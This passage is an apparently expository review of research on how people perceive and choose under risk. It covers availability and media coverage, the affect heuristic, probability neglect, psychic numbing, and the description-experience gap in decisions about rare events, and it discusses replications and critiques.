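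Absolute and relative errors can go in opposite directions, as they did for homicide. Participants put homicide deaths at less than half the true figure, but their estimate was still about twice as high as for a typical cause that killed as many people. They thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when it actually killed about half as many.

Lichtenstein and colleagues explain the specific errors mainly by availability. People's estimates were relatively high for sensational deaths, such as those from tornadoes, floods and homicide, and relatively low for "quiet killers" such as asthma and diabetes. The pattern isn't perfect, since estimates were relatively high for cancer as a whole but relatively low for breast and stomach cancer. The researchers also suggest that young people may know few victims of diseases that mostly kill the old, which would explain some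 errors regardless of how sensational the deaths are.

Many people were very confident in their wrong answers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up in which participants chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Thirty per cent gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide killed more people than suicide, when in fact suicide killed more.

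Warning people about the problem didn't help either. Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that memorable, imaginable and heavily publicised deaths tend to seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this influence their answers. They did no better than people who weren't warned. In a second attempt, students saw the average answers of earlier participants, which were badly wrong, and tried to improve on them. Students who had been given an explanation of the likely errors improved about 54% of the answers, compared with 52% for those who hadn't.

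### Newspapers or acquaintances?

Newspaper coverage probably makes some causes of death come to mind more easily than others. Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in 184 days of the local paper in Eugene, Oregon. The paper reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer, and 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common.

In a 1979 study that Slovic and colleagues describe, Combs and Slovic compared two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States and found that both had much the same bias towards covering accidents and homicide over disease. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, but the papers printed more than three times as many articles about accidents. They also printed about three times as many articles about homicide as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people.

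The number of deaths a newspaper reported from each cause correlated about 0.70 with people's estimates. After Combs and Slovic controlled for the actual death tolls, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two newspapers. Slovic and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove that newspapers distort people's estimates, because editors may also print what readers already consider important, or violent deaths may attract the attention of both editors and readers.

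News coverage still favors dramatic causes of death. Gardiner and Allan, in *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, describe a newer study in which homicide and terrorism got more coverage than chronic diseases, which account for 70% of American deaths. But the claim that people's estimates share this bias has held up less well.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for studies that repeated the 1978 work and measured both estimates and media coverage. He found two. In Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), 45 participants estimated deaths in Germany, and in Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), 85 estimated deaths in Switzerland. Using descriptions from the original research, he classed 22 of the causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic. For each study, he then ranked the causes by actual deaths, by media coverage and by participants'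 estimates.

In all three studies, dramatic causes of death ranked higher in media coverage than their death tolls justified, but they ranked too high in people's estimates only in the 1978 data. Pachur calculated that the combined results are about seven times as likely if drama has no effect on the ranking of people's estimates as if it has one. Most of the studies that collected only estimates also showed no such effect.

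In all three studies, participants had reported whether, or how often, people they knew had died of each cause. Pachur found very strong evidence that these reports predicted the estimates, even after he allowed for the actual death tolls. Media coverage predicted the estimates only in the 1978 study. Relying on acquaintances was also sensible, because in the two newer studies deaths among acquaintances matched the national ranking somewhat better than media coverage did.

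Pachur concludes that the availability heuristic is broadly right, but that people also seem to consider where an example came from, and give news stories less weight than deaths in their own social circle. His data are consistent with this, although correlations can't show that people deliberately discount the news.

His method may also miss some errors. Someone who estimates 688 tornado deaths when the true number is 90 may still rank tornadoes correctly among the 41 causes. Vivid coverage could therefore inflate people's estimates without changing how they rank the causes. Still, the popular claim that people overestimate the dangers they see on the evening news rests largely on one set of estimates from Oregon in the 1970s.

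These results concern estimated deaths, not perceived risk. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann also tested the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge a cause of death by how they feel about it. Deaths among participants' acquaintances were the best predictor of judgments overall, and clearly the best for estimates of frequency. Feelings mattered relatively more when participants rated how risky a cause was. Someone may therefore estimate tornado deaths from what has happened to people she knows, yet rate tornadoes as very risky because the thought of one frightens her.

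Recalling acquaintances is also of little use for judging the rarest disasters. Hardly anyone knows a person who died in a nuclear attack, so this method gives an estimate of zero whether the chance of a nuclear war next year is one in 50 or one in 50,000. People who give a higher estimate must base it on something other than deaths among people they know.

### Events with no examples to recall

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge such events by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes to mind and nearly impossible if none does. They add that people mostly think of simple stories in which few things change, and that one compelling story can make it harder to think of others. They mention that a film about an accidental nuclear war may temporarily make such a war seem more likely. All this was speculation,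 since their experiments used only questions with a correct answer, such as the number of names on a list.

Past experience may also limit what people can imagine. Tversky and Kahneman cite the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living and working on American flood plains in the early 1960s. The largest recent flood seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that worried them, and they found it hard to picture a flood unlike any that had occurred. Availability led them to underestimate the danger, because a larger flood was possible but nobody remembered one.

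In a study published in 1978, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People then considered the result they had imagined more likely. Imagining a victory gave them no new information about the voters, so the act of imagining it seems to have changed their judgment. But it may also have prompted them to think of reasons why that candidate would win, in which case ease of imagination is only part of the explanation.

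Sherman and colleagues (1985) varied how easy an event was to imagine. They told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were told it had familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others were told it had symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. When the symptoms were hard to picture, trying to imagine the disease made students think they were less likely to catch it.

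The second result is more informative because it suggests that thinking about an event doesn't always make it seem more likely. Students seem to have treated the difficulty of imagining the disease as evidence against catching it, much as people in the assertiveness experiment treated difficult recall as evidence against being assertive. If the same is true of disasters, asking people to imagine a vague or unfamiliar one could make them less worried about it. But the students answered straight after the exercise, so the experiment didn't test whether such an effect lasts. A made-up illness on campus is also very different from a catastrophe that could kill millions.

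Slovic and colleagues conclude more broadly from availability that simply discussing an unlikely danger may make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In the 1970s, scientists in the field publicly warned that newly created organisms might escape and cause harm. People at first praised their openness, but increasingly frightening scenarios followed, and leading researchers soon regretted having spoken out. This case is only an anecdote, however, and people may have become more worried because they had just learned of a real possibility, which would be a reasonable response.

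Another experiment examined what can happen when nobody mentions a danger. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave students a chart of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full chart listed six kinds of problem, such as a flat battery or a faulty ignition, and a category for all other problems. Students estimated how many out of 100 failures belonged in each category. Two other groups saw charts that left out three of the six kinds.

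Students with the full chart put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems". In one of the shortened charts, this category should have risen to 46.8% to cover the missing problems, but it only doubled, and students attributed many more failures to the problems that were still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened chart also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, although they must have repaired many of the missing faults.

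## Experiments on affect: feelings and insensitivity to probability

In the availability account, people judge risk from examples they remember or imagine. Other researchers think people often consult their feelings instead. These researchers started from a puzzling finding in the rating surveys that the more benefit people see in a hazard, the less risk they tend to see in it. For example, people rate vaccines and X-rays as very beneficial and not very risky, and cigarettes and food additives as the reverse.

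In the real world, risk and benefit are more likely to rise together. Useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but people usually give up activities that are both dangerous and useless, or governments ban them.

*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) explains the puzzle by the affect heuristic, which is judging the risks and benefits of something by how good or bad it makes one feel. Someone who dislikes nuclear power uses that feeling to judge both, so the risk seems high and the benefit low. But there is a less emotional explanation. When a researcher asks how risky vaccines are, a person may weigh the side effects against the diseases that vaccines prevent and report the balance. She would then give a low risk rating because she had thought about the benefits, whatever she felt.

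### Time pressure and one-sided information

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry should rely more on feeling because they have less time to weigh pros and cons. They had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. About half saw a clock that ran out after 5.2 seconds, and the computer then beeped until they answered. The others took as long as they liked.

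The researchers then correlated each student's risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their extreme ratings could have produced the result on their own. The average correlation was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. This is weak evidence because the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The time pressure was also mild, since students under it took about 4.4 seconds per rating and the others about 5.5.

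A second experiment tested the explanation more directly. Students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only the risks or only the benefits. One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, that federal regulators worked at every plant and that the Three Mile Island accident had not harmed anyone's health. Their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits.

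The averages make the effect look more regular than it was. Across all the texts and technologies, the rating that a text was meant to change moved in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the original texts and 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The table shows the average change in the unmentioned rating for the three technologies.

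| What the text said | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| The risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| The benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| The benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held up well. The fourth failed, because people who read that a technology had little benefit did not consider it riskier. It had also failed for nuclear power and food preservatives in the original experiment. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not arouse much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom very dangerous.

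So information about risk reliably changes how beneficial people think a technology is. It is unclear whether feelings cause this change, because neither experiment measured how people felt about the technologies. Efendic and colleagues say that a more cognitive explanation remains possible. For example, people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

Some readers may also have drawn sensible conclusions from the texts. The text on the benefits of nuclear power stated that it already produced a substantial share of American electricity, and a reader could infer that such a widely used technology must be reasonably safe.

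### Fear that does not follow the odds

The affect heuristic concerns what people believe about a hazard, whereas *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) concerns what they do. The paper points out that nearly all theories of choice assume people judge how good or bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, and then combine the two. According to its risk-as-feelings hypothesis, the fear people feel while deciding can also drive their behaviour directly, even against their own estimate of the danger. For example, a visitor to a tall tower may be certain that its glass floor will hold and still be unable to step onto it.

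*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* uses the phrase more loosely, for all fast and instinctive reactions to danger, and contrasts it with "risk as analysis". The narrower claim is easier to test because it implies that people's fear may not match the probability they estimate. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had about the same heart rate whether the chance of receiving it was 50% or 100%.

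Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, looked for the same pattern in choices. They proposed that people respond strongly when the chance of an emotional outcome goes from none to some, or from near-certainty to certainty, but only weakly to changes in between. In prospect theory, this means the probability weighting function should be more curved for such outcomes than for money.

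Their best-known experiment asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock, or a loss of $20. The median answers were:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |
| Loss of $20 | $1 | $18 |

The amounts people would pay to avoid losing money were fairly close to the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80, though they overpaid to avoid the unlikely loss. When the probability of the shock rose 99-fold, the amount they would pay to avoid it rose by less than half.

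Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability could not sensibly give both prices, but we can't tell from the prices alone which one is wrong. If $10 is the right price for avoiding a near-certain shock, people should pay only about 10 cents, not $7, to avoid a 1% chance of one. If $7 is right for the 1% chance, they should pay almost $700 to avoid the near-certain shock.

Another of their experiments used a pleasant outcome. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. The kiss was preferred by 35% when they imagined being certain to get their choice, and by 70% when they imagined only a 1% chance of getting it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment in *Many Labs 2* with 7,218 people in many places. Of these, 51% preferred the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction.

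FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this failed replication as the only one, so it includes no direct replication of the shock experiment. However, the kiss experiment tested the same theory, and its failure to replicate is a good reason not to rely heavily on the $7 and $10 figures.

### Probability neglect and its critics

In 2002 Sunstein named the pattern "probability neglect". He claimed that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how likely it is. He drew partly on the shock experiment, and he worried that public fear would lead governments to spend heavily on dreadful but extremely unlikely dangers.

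Taken literally, the claim is false even for the shock experiment, since people would pay somewhat more to avoid the likely shock. A more plausible version is that emotion makes people less sensitive to probability, but evidence from real shocks counts against this too. In *A shocking experiment* (2007), people chose between gambles that could give them electric shocks. The probability weights inferred from their choices were similar to those that earlier studies had found for losses of money. Comparing separate studies could miss a modest difference, but there is no sign of a large drop in sensitivity.

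*Valuing Money and Things* offers a different explanation of the original result. People can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability: 1% of $20 is 20 cents. A shock has no dollar amount to multiply, so people asked about a 1% chance of one may name any amount that sounds reasonable. If so, they should be just as insensitive to the probability of a non-monetary outcome that stirs little emotion.

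The most detailed test of probability neglect used drug side effects. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, such as memory loss, insomnia and fever. The students then chose between pairs of drugs with different side effects and probabilities. They also faced the same choices with each side effect replaced by the sum they had named.

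Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A causes fever with a probability of 15%, and drug B causes insomnia with a probability of 10%. The expected loss is 0.15 × 20 = 3 francs for drug A and 0.10 × 25 = 2.50 francs for drug B, so a student who weighs outcomes by their probability takes drug B. A student who ignores the probabilities takes drug A to avoid insomnia, the worse side effect.

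On average, the students reversed their preference between the two versions of a problem 46% of the time. Pachur and colleagues checked which rule best described each student's choices. For money, 60% of the students followed expected value and 5% ignored the probabilities. For side effects, 30% followed expected value and 45% ignored the probabilities. The rest fitted neither rule. In a similar experiment with pleasant outcomes (hotel amenities such as a sea view or a sauna), the share who ignored the probabilities rose from about 4% for money to 39% for amenities.

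In a further experiment, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. When the outcomes were amounts of money, they looked at both equally often. When the outcomes were side effects, they opened the outcome boxes an average of 4.5 times per problem and the probability boxes 4.0 times, so they paid less attention to the probabilities but were far from ignoring them. Pachur and colleagues also found that a model in which people distort the probabilities of side effects fitted these choices about as well as one in which they ignore those probabilities.

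The students rated the side effects as more upsetting than the equivalent sums of money, as the emotional explanation requires. But they rated having a fever at only 5.0 out of 10 for upset, and losing the sum they would pay to avoid memory loss at 7.5. If emotion alone makes people less sensitive to probability, they should neglect the odds more for that loss than for the fever. The experiment compared all the side effects with all the sums, so it cannot separate the influence of emotion from the difficulty of using a side effect, such as a fever, in a calculation.

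Calculation is difficult for real disasters because there is no natural number for how bad a war or an epidemic is. People may therefore respond too little to the probability of such events even when they are calm about them.

### Is dread a feeling or a judgment of severity?

Psychologists often cite the dread dimension of the rating surveys as evidence that emotion governs perceived risk. Sjöberg objects that this dimension, which includes ratings of deadliness as well as gut-level dread, mostly measures how severe people think the consequences would be.

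Even the single question about dread measures the respondent's own emotions poorly, because it asks whether *people* dread the risk. Someone who has never worried about nuclear power can truthfully answer that people dread it.

The word "affect" has a similar ambiguity. In *The affect heuristic*, Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) define it as a quality of goodness or badness that a person experiences as a feeling, "with or without consciousness". On this definition, someone who calmly thinks nuclear power is a bad idea may count as having negative affect towards it. This makes the affect heuristic hard to distinguish from the less surprising claim that people who think badly of a technology rate it badly on most questions.

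Researchers can avoid this problem by changing people's feelings without changing the facts, but such experiments have given mixed results. Efendic and colleagues describe a study by Keller and others (2006) in which people who looked at photographs of flooded houses rated the risk higher. Photographs of floods also make floods easier to remember and imagine, so the result could be due to availability rather than feelings.

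Mood is a cleaner test because it is unrelated to the hazard. Västfjäll and others (2014) found that a bad mood strengthened the inverse relation between risk and benefit, whereas Efendic and colleagues found a stronger relation among people who felt more pleasant. But Efendic and colleagues measured moods rather than inducing them, and few of their participants felt bad, so the two findings may not conflict. Even so, together they hardly establish that a passing feeling affects judgments of risk in any simple way.

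These doubts apply more to the rating scales than to fear itself. Phobias show that fear can override a person's own estimate of danger. We cannot tell from the surveys how much of the high rating for nuclear hazards comes from this kind of fear and how much comes from the belief that a nuclear disaster would kill a great many people.

### One large event or many small ones

Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013), in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, question whether it is a bias to fear a danger that kills 1,000 people once in ten years more than one that kills 100 people every year. Many writers say it is, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Bodemer and colleagues used computer simulations, not experiments with people, to compare populations that lost the same number of members all at once or gradually. The sudden loss left the population smaller over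 time, especially when it killed children and young adults, because people who die early do not have the children they would have had later.

An imaginary island of 1,000 people shows how large the difference can be. Births there exceed ordinary deaths by ten a year, or 1% of the population. If accidents also kill ten people every year, the population stays at 1,000, and accidents kill 1,000 people over a century. A single accident that killed all 1,000 inhabitants today would cause the same number of deaths but leave the island empty.

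For disasters that most people survive, the difference is much smaller. Suppose accidents kill 200 islanders. If they all die at the end of the first year, about 886 people remain after ten years. If 20 die each year instead, about 895 remain. Timing matters as much as the size of the event, since a single accident at the end of the tenth year would leave about 905. The argument is therefore a strong reason to fear an event that could destroy a whole community, but a weak reason to fear an air crash more than the same number of road deaths. It also does not show whether anybody fears large disasters because of their effect on future population.

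In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) asked people how much they feared dangers that could kill different numbers of people. They ran nine experiments, using several scenarios and samples from different countries. People feared an event that could kill 100 people more than one that could kill 10, but feared one that could kill 1,000 no more than one that could kill 100. When the researchers asked how many deaths would cause the greatest possible fear, the median answer was 100.

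They suggest that people are most sensitive to losses about the size of their social circle, since few people keep in regular contact with more than about 100 others. In the past, losing such a group might have threatened a person's own survival. The experiments fit this idea but do not test the claim about the past, and a simpler explanation is that fear reaches its maximum at a fairly low death toll. Under either explanation, the results seem to conflict with the idea that dread rises with the size of a disaster. People know that 1,000 deaths are worse than 100 and may rate them as more severe without feeling any more afraid.

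### More victims without more feeling

Psychic numbing is the failure of feeling to grow with the number of victims. It raises the worry that people will care too little about the largest disasters, which is the reverse of Sunstein's worry. In an early experiment, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people about aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People were less willing to send the aid when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. But this measures sensitivity to the *proportion* of people saved, and does not show that a larger disaster arouses no more feeling than a smaller one.

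Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, linked numbing to affect more directly. They argued that a person who calculates what something is worth should value four of it well above one, while a person who goes by feeling mostly notices whether it is there at all. In their main illustration, people considered donating money to save one panda or four. People offered more for four than for one when dots on a chart stood for the pandas, but about the same for either number when they saw pictures.

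Because the experiment varied the pictures and the number separately, it suggests that a vivid image can raise concern for one victim and also stop concern from rising with the number of victims. However, the experiment involved only pandas, and no more than four of them, so the result may not hold for people or for larger numbers.

The effect is also small where researchers have checked it. FORRT's entry for *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists one replication, by Feldman and Tam (2021), with mixed results. They reproduced an experiment in which the value of a reward mattered less to people when it came as music books than as cash. The effect accounted for about 2% of the variation in people's answers in the original and about 1% in the replication. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between shocks and money, because cash is easier to calculate with than music books.

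Experiments on donations to famine victims come closer to a real catastrophe. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl, and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced the average gift to $1.43. But Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated this research with about 1,000 people and found no advantage for the single victim. The original result also does not isolate the effect of the number of victims, because only the girl had a name and a face.

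The evidence better supports the weaker claim, that concern does not rise in proportion to the numbers, than the stronger claim that it falls as they rise. Even the weaker effect is enough to cause serious errors. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill 100 people amounts to 0.0001 expected deaths. A 1% chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million amounts to 1 million expected deaths, ten billion times as many. Someone who fears both equally is worrying far too much about the accident, far too little about the disaster, or both. They may well fear the accident more if they have seen pictures of it and know the disaster only as a number.

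## Choice experiments: rare events described and rare events experienced

In most of the experiments on availability and affect, researchers told people about a danger and asked what they thought of it. Hertwig and colleagues instead tested whether people choose differently when they discover the odds for themselves than when they are told the same odds.

The participants were 100 students at the Technion, a university in Haifa. Fifty read descriptions of gambles on a computer screen and chose the ones they preferred. The other fifty saw two unmarked buttons. Each click on a button showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students neither won nor lost money on these draws. They could click as often as they liked, in any order, and then chose which button to play once for real money. Each student faced three of the six problems below, so 25 students in each group answered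 each problem.

| Problem | Option with the higher expected value | Other option | Chose the higher-value option after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 2 | 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 3 | Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| 4 | Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
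| 5 | 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

In Problem 1 the rare event is the 20% chance of winning nothing. Only 36% of the students who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who sampled. The chance of winning nothing apparently mattered a good deal to the readers and very little to the samplers.

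Problem 3 most resembles a decision about a rare disaster. One option is a certain loss of 3 points, like an insurance premium. The other is a 10% chance of losing 32 points, an expected loss of 3.2. Among the readers, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of the samplers.

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if samplers gave the rare event less weight than readers did, and it was small enough to be chance only in Problem 2. It is less clear how far either group was from weighing the odds correctly. In Problem 5, for example, readers should have taken the gamble if they overweighted the 10% chance of winning 32, but only 48% did, perhaps because the others disliked the risk.

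An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev (2003) left open whether experience or repetition was responsible for the difference. Their participants chose between two buttons hundreds of times and won or lost points each time. With the gamble from Problem 1, they chose the 80% chance of winning 4 in 63% of cases, compared with only 20% of people in an earlier study that described the odds. Hertwig and colleagues had participants make only one real choice per problem and found much the same pattern, so repeated choosing isn't necessary for the effect.

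### How a small sample hides a rare event

Much of the difference arises because people who draw small samples are more likely to see too few rare events than too many. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a loss, so the expected number of losses is two per person. The chance of seeing none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 27%. About 390 people therefore see fewer than two losses, 285 see two, and 323 see more. The average is still two because some people see four or five.

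The students in the experiment made even fewer draws, with a median of 15 per problem, or about seven per button. Someone who draws seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing an event with a 10% probability. Across the six problems, 78% of the samplers saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Eighteen of the 25 samplers in Problem 5 never saw the prize of 32, so they could not give it any weight in their choice.

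Random drawing doesn't fully explain these figures. In Problems 1 and 4, where the rare event was a zero with a probability of 20%, students saw it less often than expected in 49 of 50 cases. If everyone had drawn seven times, this should have happened in about 58% of cases, and no fixed number of draws would raise that above 80%. The students may have been unlucky, or they may have decided when to stop based on what they had just seen. Either way, their samples were less representative than random drawing would normally produce, which may have made the gap in this experiment unusually large.

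The outcomes students saw strongly affected their choices. In Problem 3, 12 samplers saw the loss of 32 less often than expected, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected, six (46%) gambled. This is not far from the 36% of readers who did, though the numbers of students are very small.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people stop early because short-term memory holds only about seven items. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, discuss another explanation, that a small sample makes the choice easier. In Problem 3, the two options look almost equally bad after 100 draws, but after five draws the gamble has most likely produced no loss, so the choice seems obvious.

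People draw more samples when they have more reason to. Wulff and colleagues report that when one team multiplied the payments by ten, the typical number of draws rose from 11 to 33. In another experiment, people in a fearful mood drew about 45 times, compared with about 28 for people in a happy mood. Fear may lead people to gather more information about a danger, at least when they can do so safely by clicking a button.

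### Recent draws

Someone who has seen a rare event may still give it little weight if it happened long ago, because the latest draws influence choices more than earlier ones do. This effect, called recency, reduces the weight given to rare events, since they are seldom among the latest draws. If a person relies only on her last four draws, an event with a 10% chance on each draw has a 66% chance of not being among them, however many draws she made before.

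To test for a recency effect, Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws from each button into an earlier and a later half, then predicted the student's choice from the average result in each half. The earlier draws predicted 59% of choices correctly and the later draws 75%.

Later studies disagreed about whether recency exists, and Wulff and colleagues found a likely reason. Recency appeared when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, though later draws predicted their choices only about four to eight percentage points better than earlier ones. When the experimenter fixed the number of draws, early and late draws predicted choices equally well.

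This makes forgetting an unlikely explanation, because people forget early draws no matter who decides when to stop. Experiments that fixed the number of draws also usually required more of them, which should have made forgetting worse. Recency may instead come from the decision to stop. A student who stops as soon as one button looks clearly better will tend to have final draws that favour her choice, even if she gives every draw the same weight.

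### Is the gap only sampling error?

Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argue that sampling error, the difference between an event's true probability and how often it occurs in a person's sample, explains almost the whole gap. In Problem 6, a person who draws eight times from the gamble with a 2.5% chance of winning 32 has an 82% chance of seeing only zeros. For the other gamble, that chance is 10%. After eight draws from each, about 73 people in 100 would therefore think that one button pays nothing and the other sometimes pays 3 points. Choosing the second is sensible given what they saw, but the researchers, who know about the prize of 32, count it as underweighting the rare event.

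Fox and Hadar obtained the original data and checked the choices against prospect theory, using the standard formula for decision weights. The theory predicted most of the samplers' choices from the frequencies each student had seen, but not from the true probabilities.

They also repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, who made choices and estimated the probabilities. The estimates were accurate. Their median correlation with the frequencies in the students' own samples was 0.97. Prospect theory correctly predicted 40% of the choices using the true probabilities and 63% using the students' estimates.

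This is good evidence that sampling error matters, but weak evidence that samplers overweight rare events as prospect theory assumes. A coin toss would predict 50% of the choices correctly, so 63% is not impressive. Almost any theory of choice would also make many of the same correct predictions, because anyone who has seen one button pay only zeros will prefer a button that sometimes pays 3.

Barron and Ursino (2013) eliminated sampling error in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. They recruited 121 students in the Boston area and gave some of them two virtual boxes of 100 balls, each ball marked with a prize. These students drew every ball from both boxes and could keep a tally on paper. The computer then refilled the boxes, and each student chose one and drew a single ball from it for real money. A second group read the same odds.

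One box offered a large but unlikely prize, either a 10% chance of $40 or a 20% chance of $20, while the other offered a smaller but likely prize. Students who had read the odds chose the unlikely prize 56% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had drawn all the balls and so had the same information.

Barron and Ursino's result shows that rare events count for less after experience than after description. They conclude that experience leads people to underweight rare events, but their method can't establish this. They had first used described gambles to adjust the smaller prize for each student until the student liked both options about equally. Suppose a student overweights a described 10% chance of $40 and treats it as equal to a 90% chance of $6, although the expected values are $4 and $5.40. If she later draws all the balls and prefers the $6 box, she may be weighing the odds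 correctly.

Their second experiment compared what people did with what they believed. In each of 100 rounds, 24 students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 15% chance of losing 20, which have the same expected loss. They saw the results of both options after each choice. This prevents the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after a bad loss and so never find out that it is usually harmless.

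In the last 50 rounds, the students took the gamble 80% of the time and estimated the chance of the large loss at 27% on average, although it had occurred in only about 16% of rounds. At 27%, the gamble's expected loss would be 5.4 points, much worse than the certain loss of 3. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the chance of the large loss and chose as if it were less likely than it was.

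Barron and Ursino suggest that people base their choices on a few rounds they happen to remember. A person who recalls only two rounds has a 72% chance of remembering no large loss, and the gamble then seems to carry no risk of loss. But nobody in this experiment read the odds, and many people would rather gamble than accept a certain loss anyway, so we can't tell how much of the 80% is due to experience. Fox and Hadar's students also estimated probabilities accurately, so the overestimation may not be general.

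### Seventy thousand choices

Wulff and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which participants sampled freely before making a single choice. They combined 45,239 choices from experience by 4,400 people with 31,353 choices from description by 2,208 people. The raw data are public under the title *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018).

The average gap was 9.7 percentage points on a simple measure, which compares how often each group chose the option that looks better if the rare event is given little weight. On a measure based on prospect theory, it was 13.4 points. Both are far below the original 36. The gap also differed greatly between types of problem, as shown here in percentage points on the simple measure.

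| Type of problem | Rarest event below about 15% | Rarest event above about 15% | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain outcome or a gamble | 23.5 | 17.1 | 19.7 |
| Two gambles | 6.7 | −2.7 | 2.1 |

When both options are gambles, each may contain a rare event that people see too seldom, and the two effects can cancel out. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between gambles, so the estimate of the gap for these choices depends heavily on those studies. Deciding whether to pay for a precaution is more like choosing between a certain cost and a gamble, where the gap is large.

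People made a median of 20 draws per problem, and in 36% of cases at least one possible outcome never came up. Researchers have tried to remove this sampling error by requiring 100 draws, by making the draws match the true odds, or by telling one person the frequencies another had seen. The remaining gap ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points, with a weighted average of 14.8. Most of these experiments offered a sure outcome in many of their problems, and the usual gap for such problems is about 20 points. A rough comparison therefore suggests that most of the gap remains after these corrections.

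Different methods give different results, however. Describing one person's sample to another left a gap of only 4.8 points in one study and 10 in another. But this method can hide a real difference. If the first person never saw the prize of 32, the second may read a description of a choice between nothing and a sure 3, and nearly everyone will choose the 3.

Wulff and colleagues therefore looked for people whose samples happened to be accurate. They found 3,681 cases in which the main outcome's observed frequency was within a tenth of its true probability. A gap remained, and it appeared in five of the six problems with at least 40 such cases. But this margin was wide for some rare events. For an 80% chance of winning 4 and a 20% chance of zero, it ran from 72% to 88% for the win, so a person who had seen zero only 12% of the time still counted as having an accurate sample.

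Sampling error is thus a major cause of the gap, though probably not the only one. It is much less certain that people underweight the rare events they have seen. Wulff and colleagues list 12 published analyses that found underweighting after experience and 14 that found overweighting. Two of the teams reached opposite conclusions from the same data.

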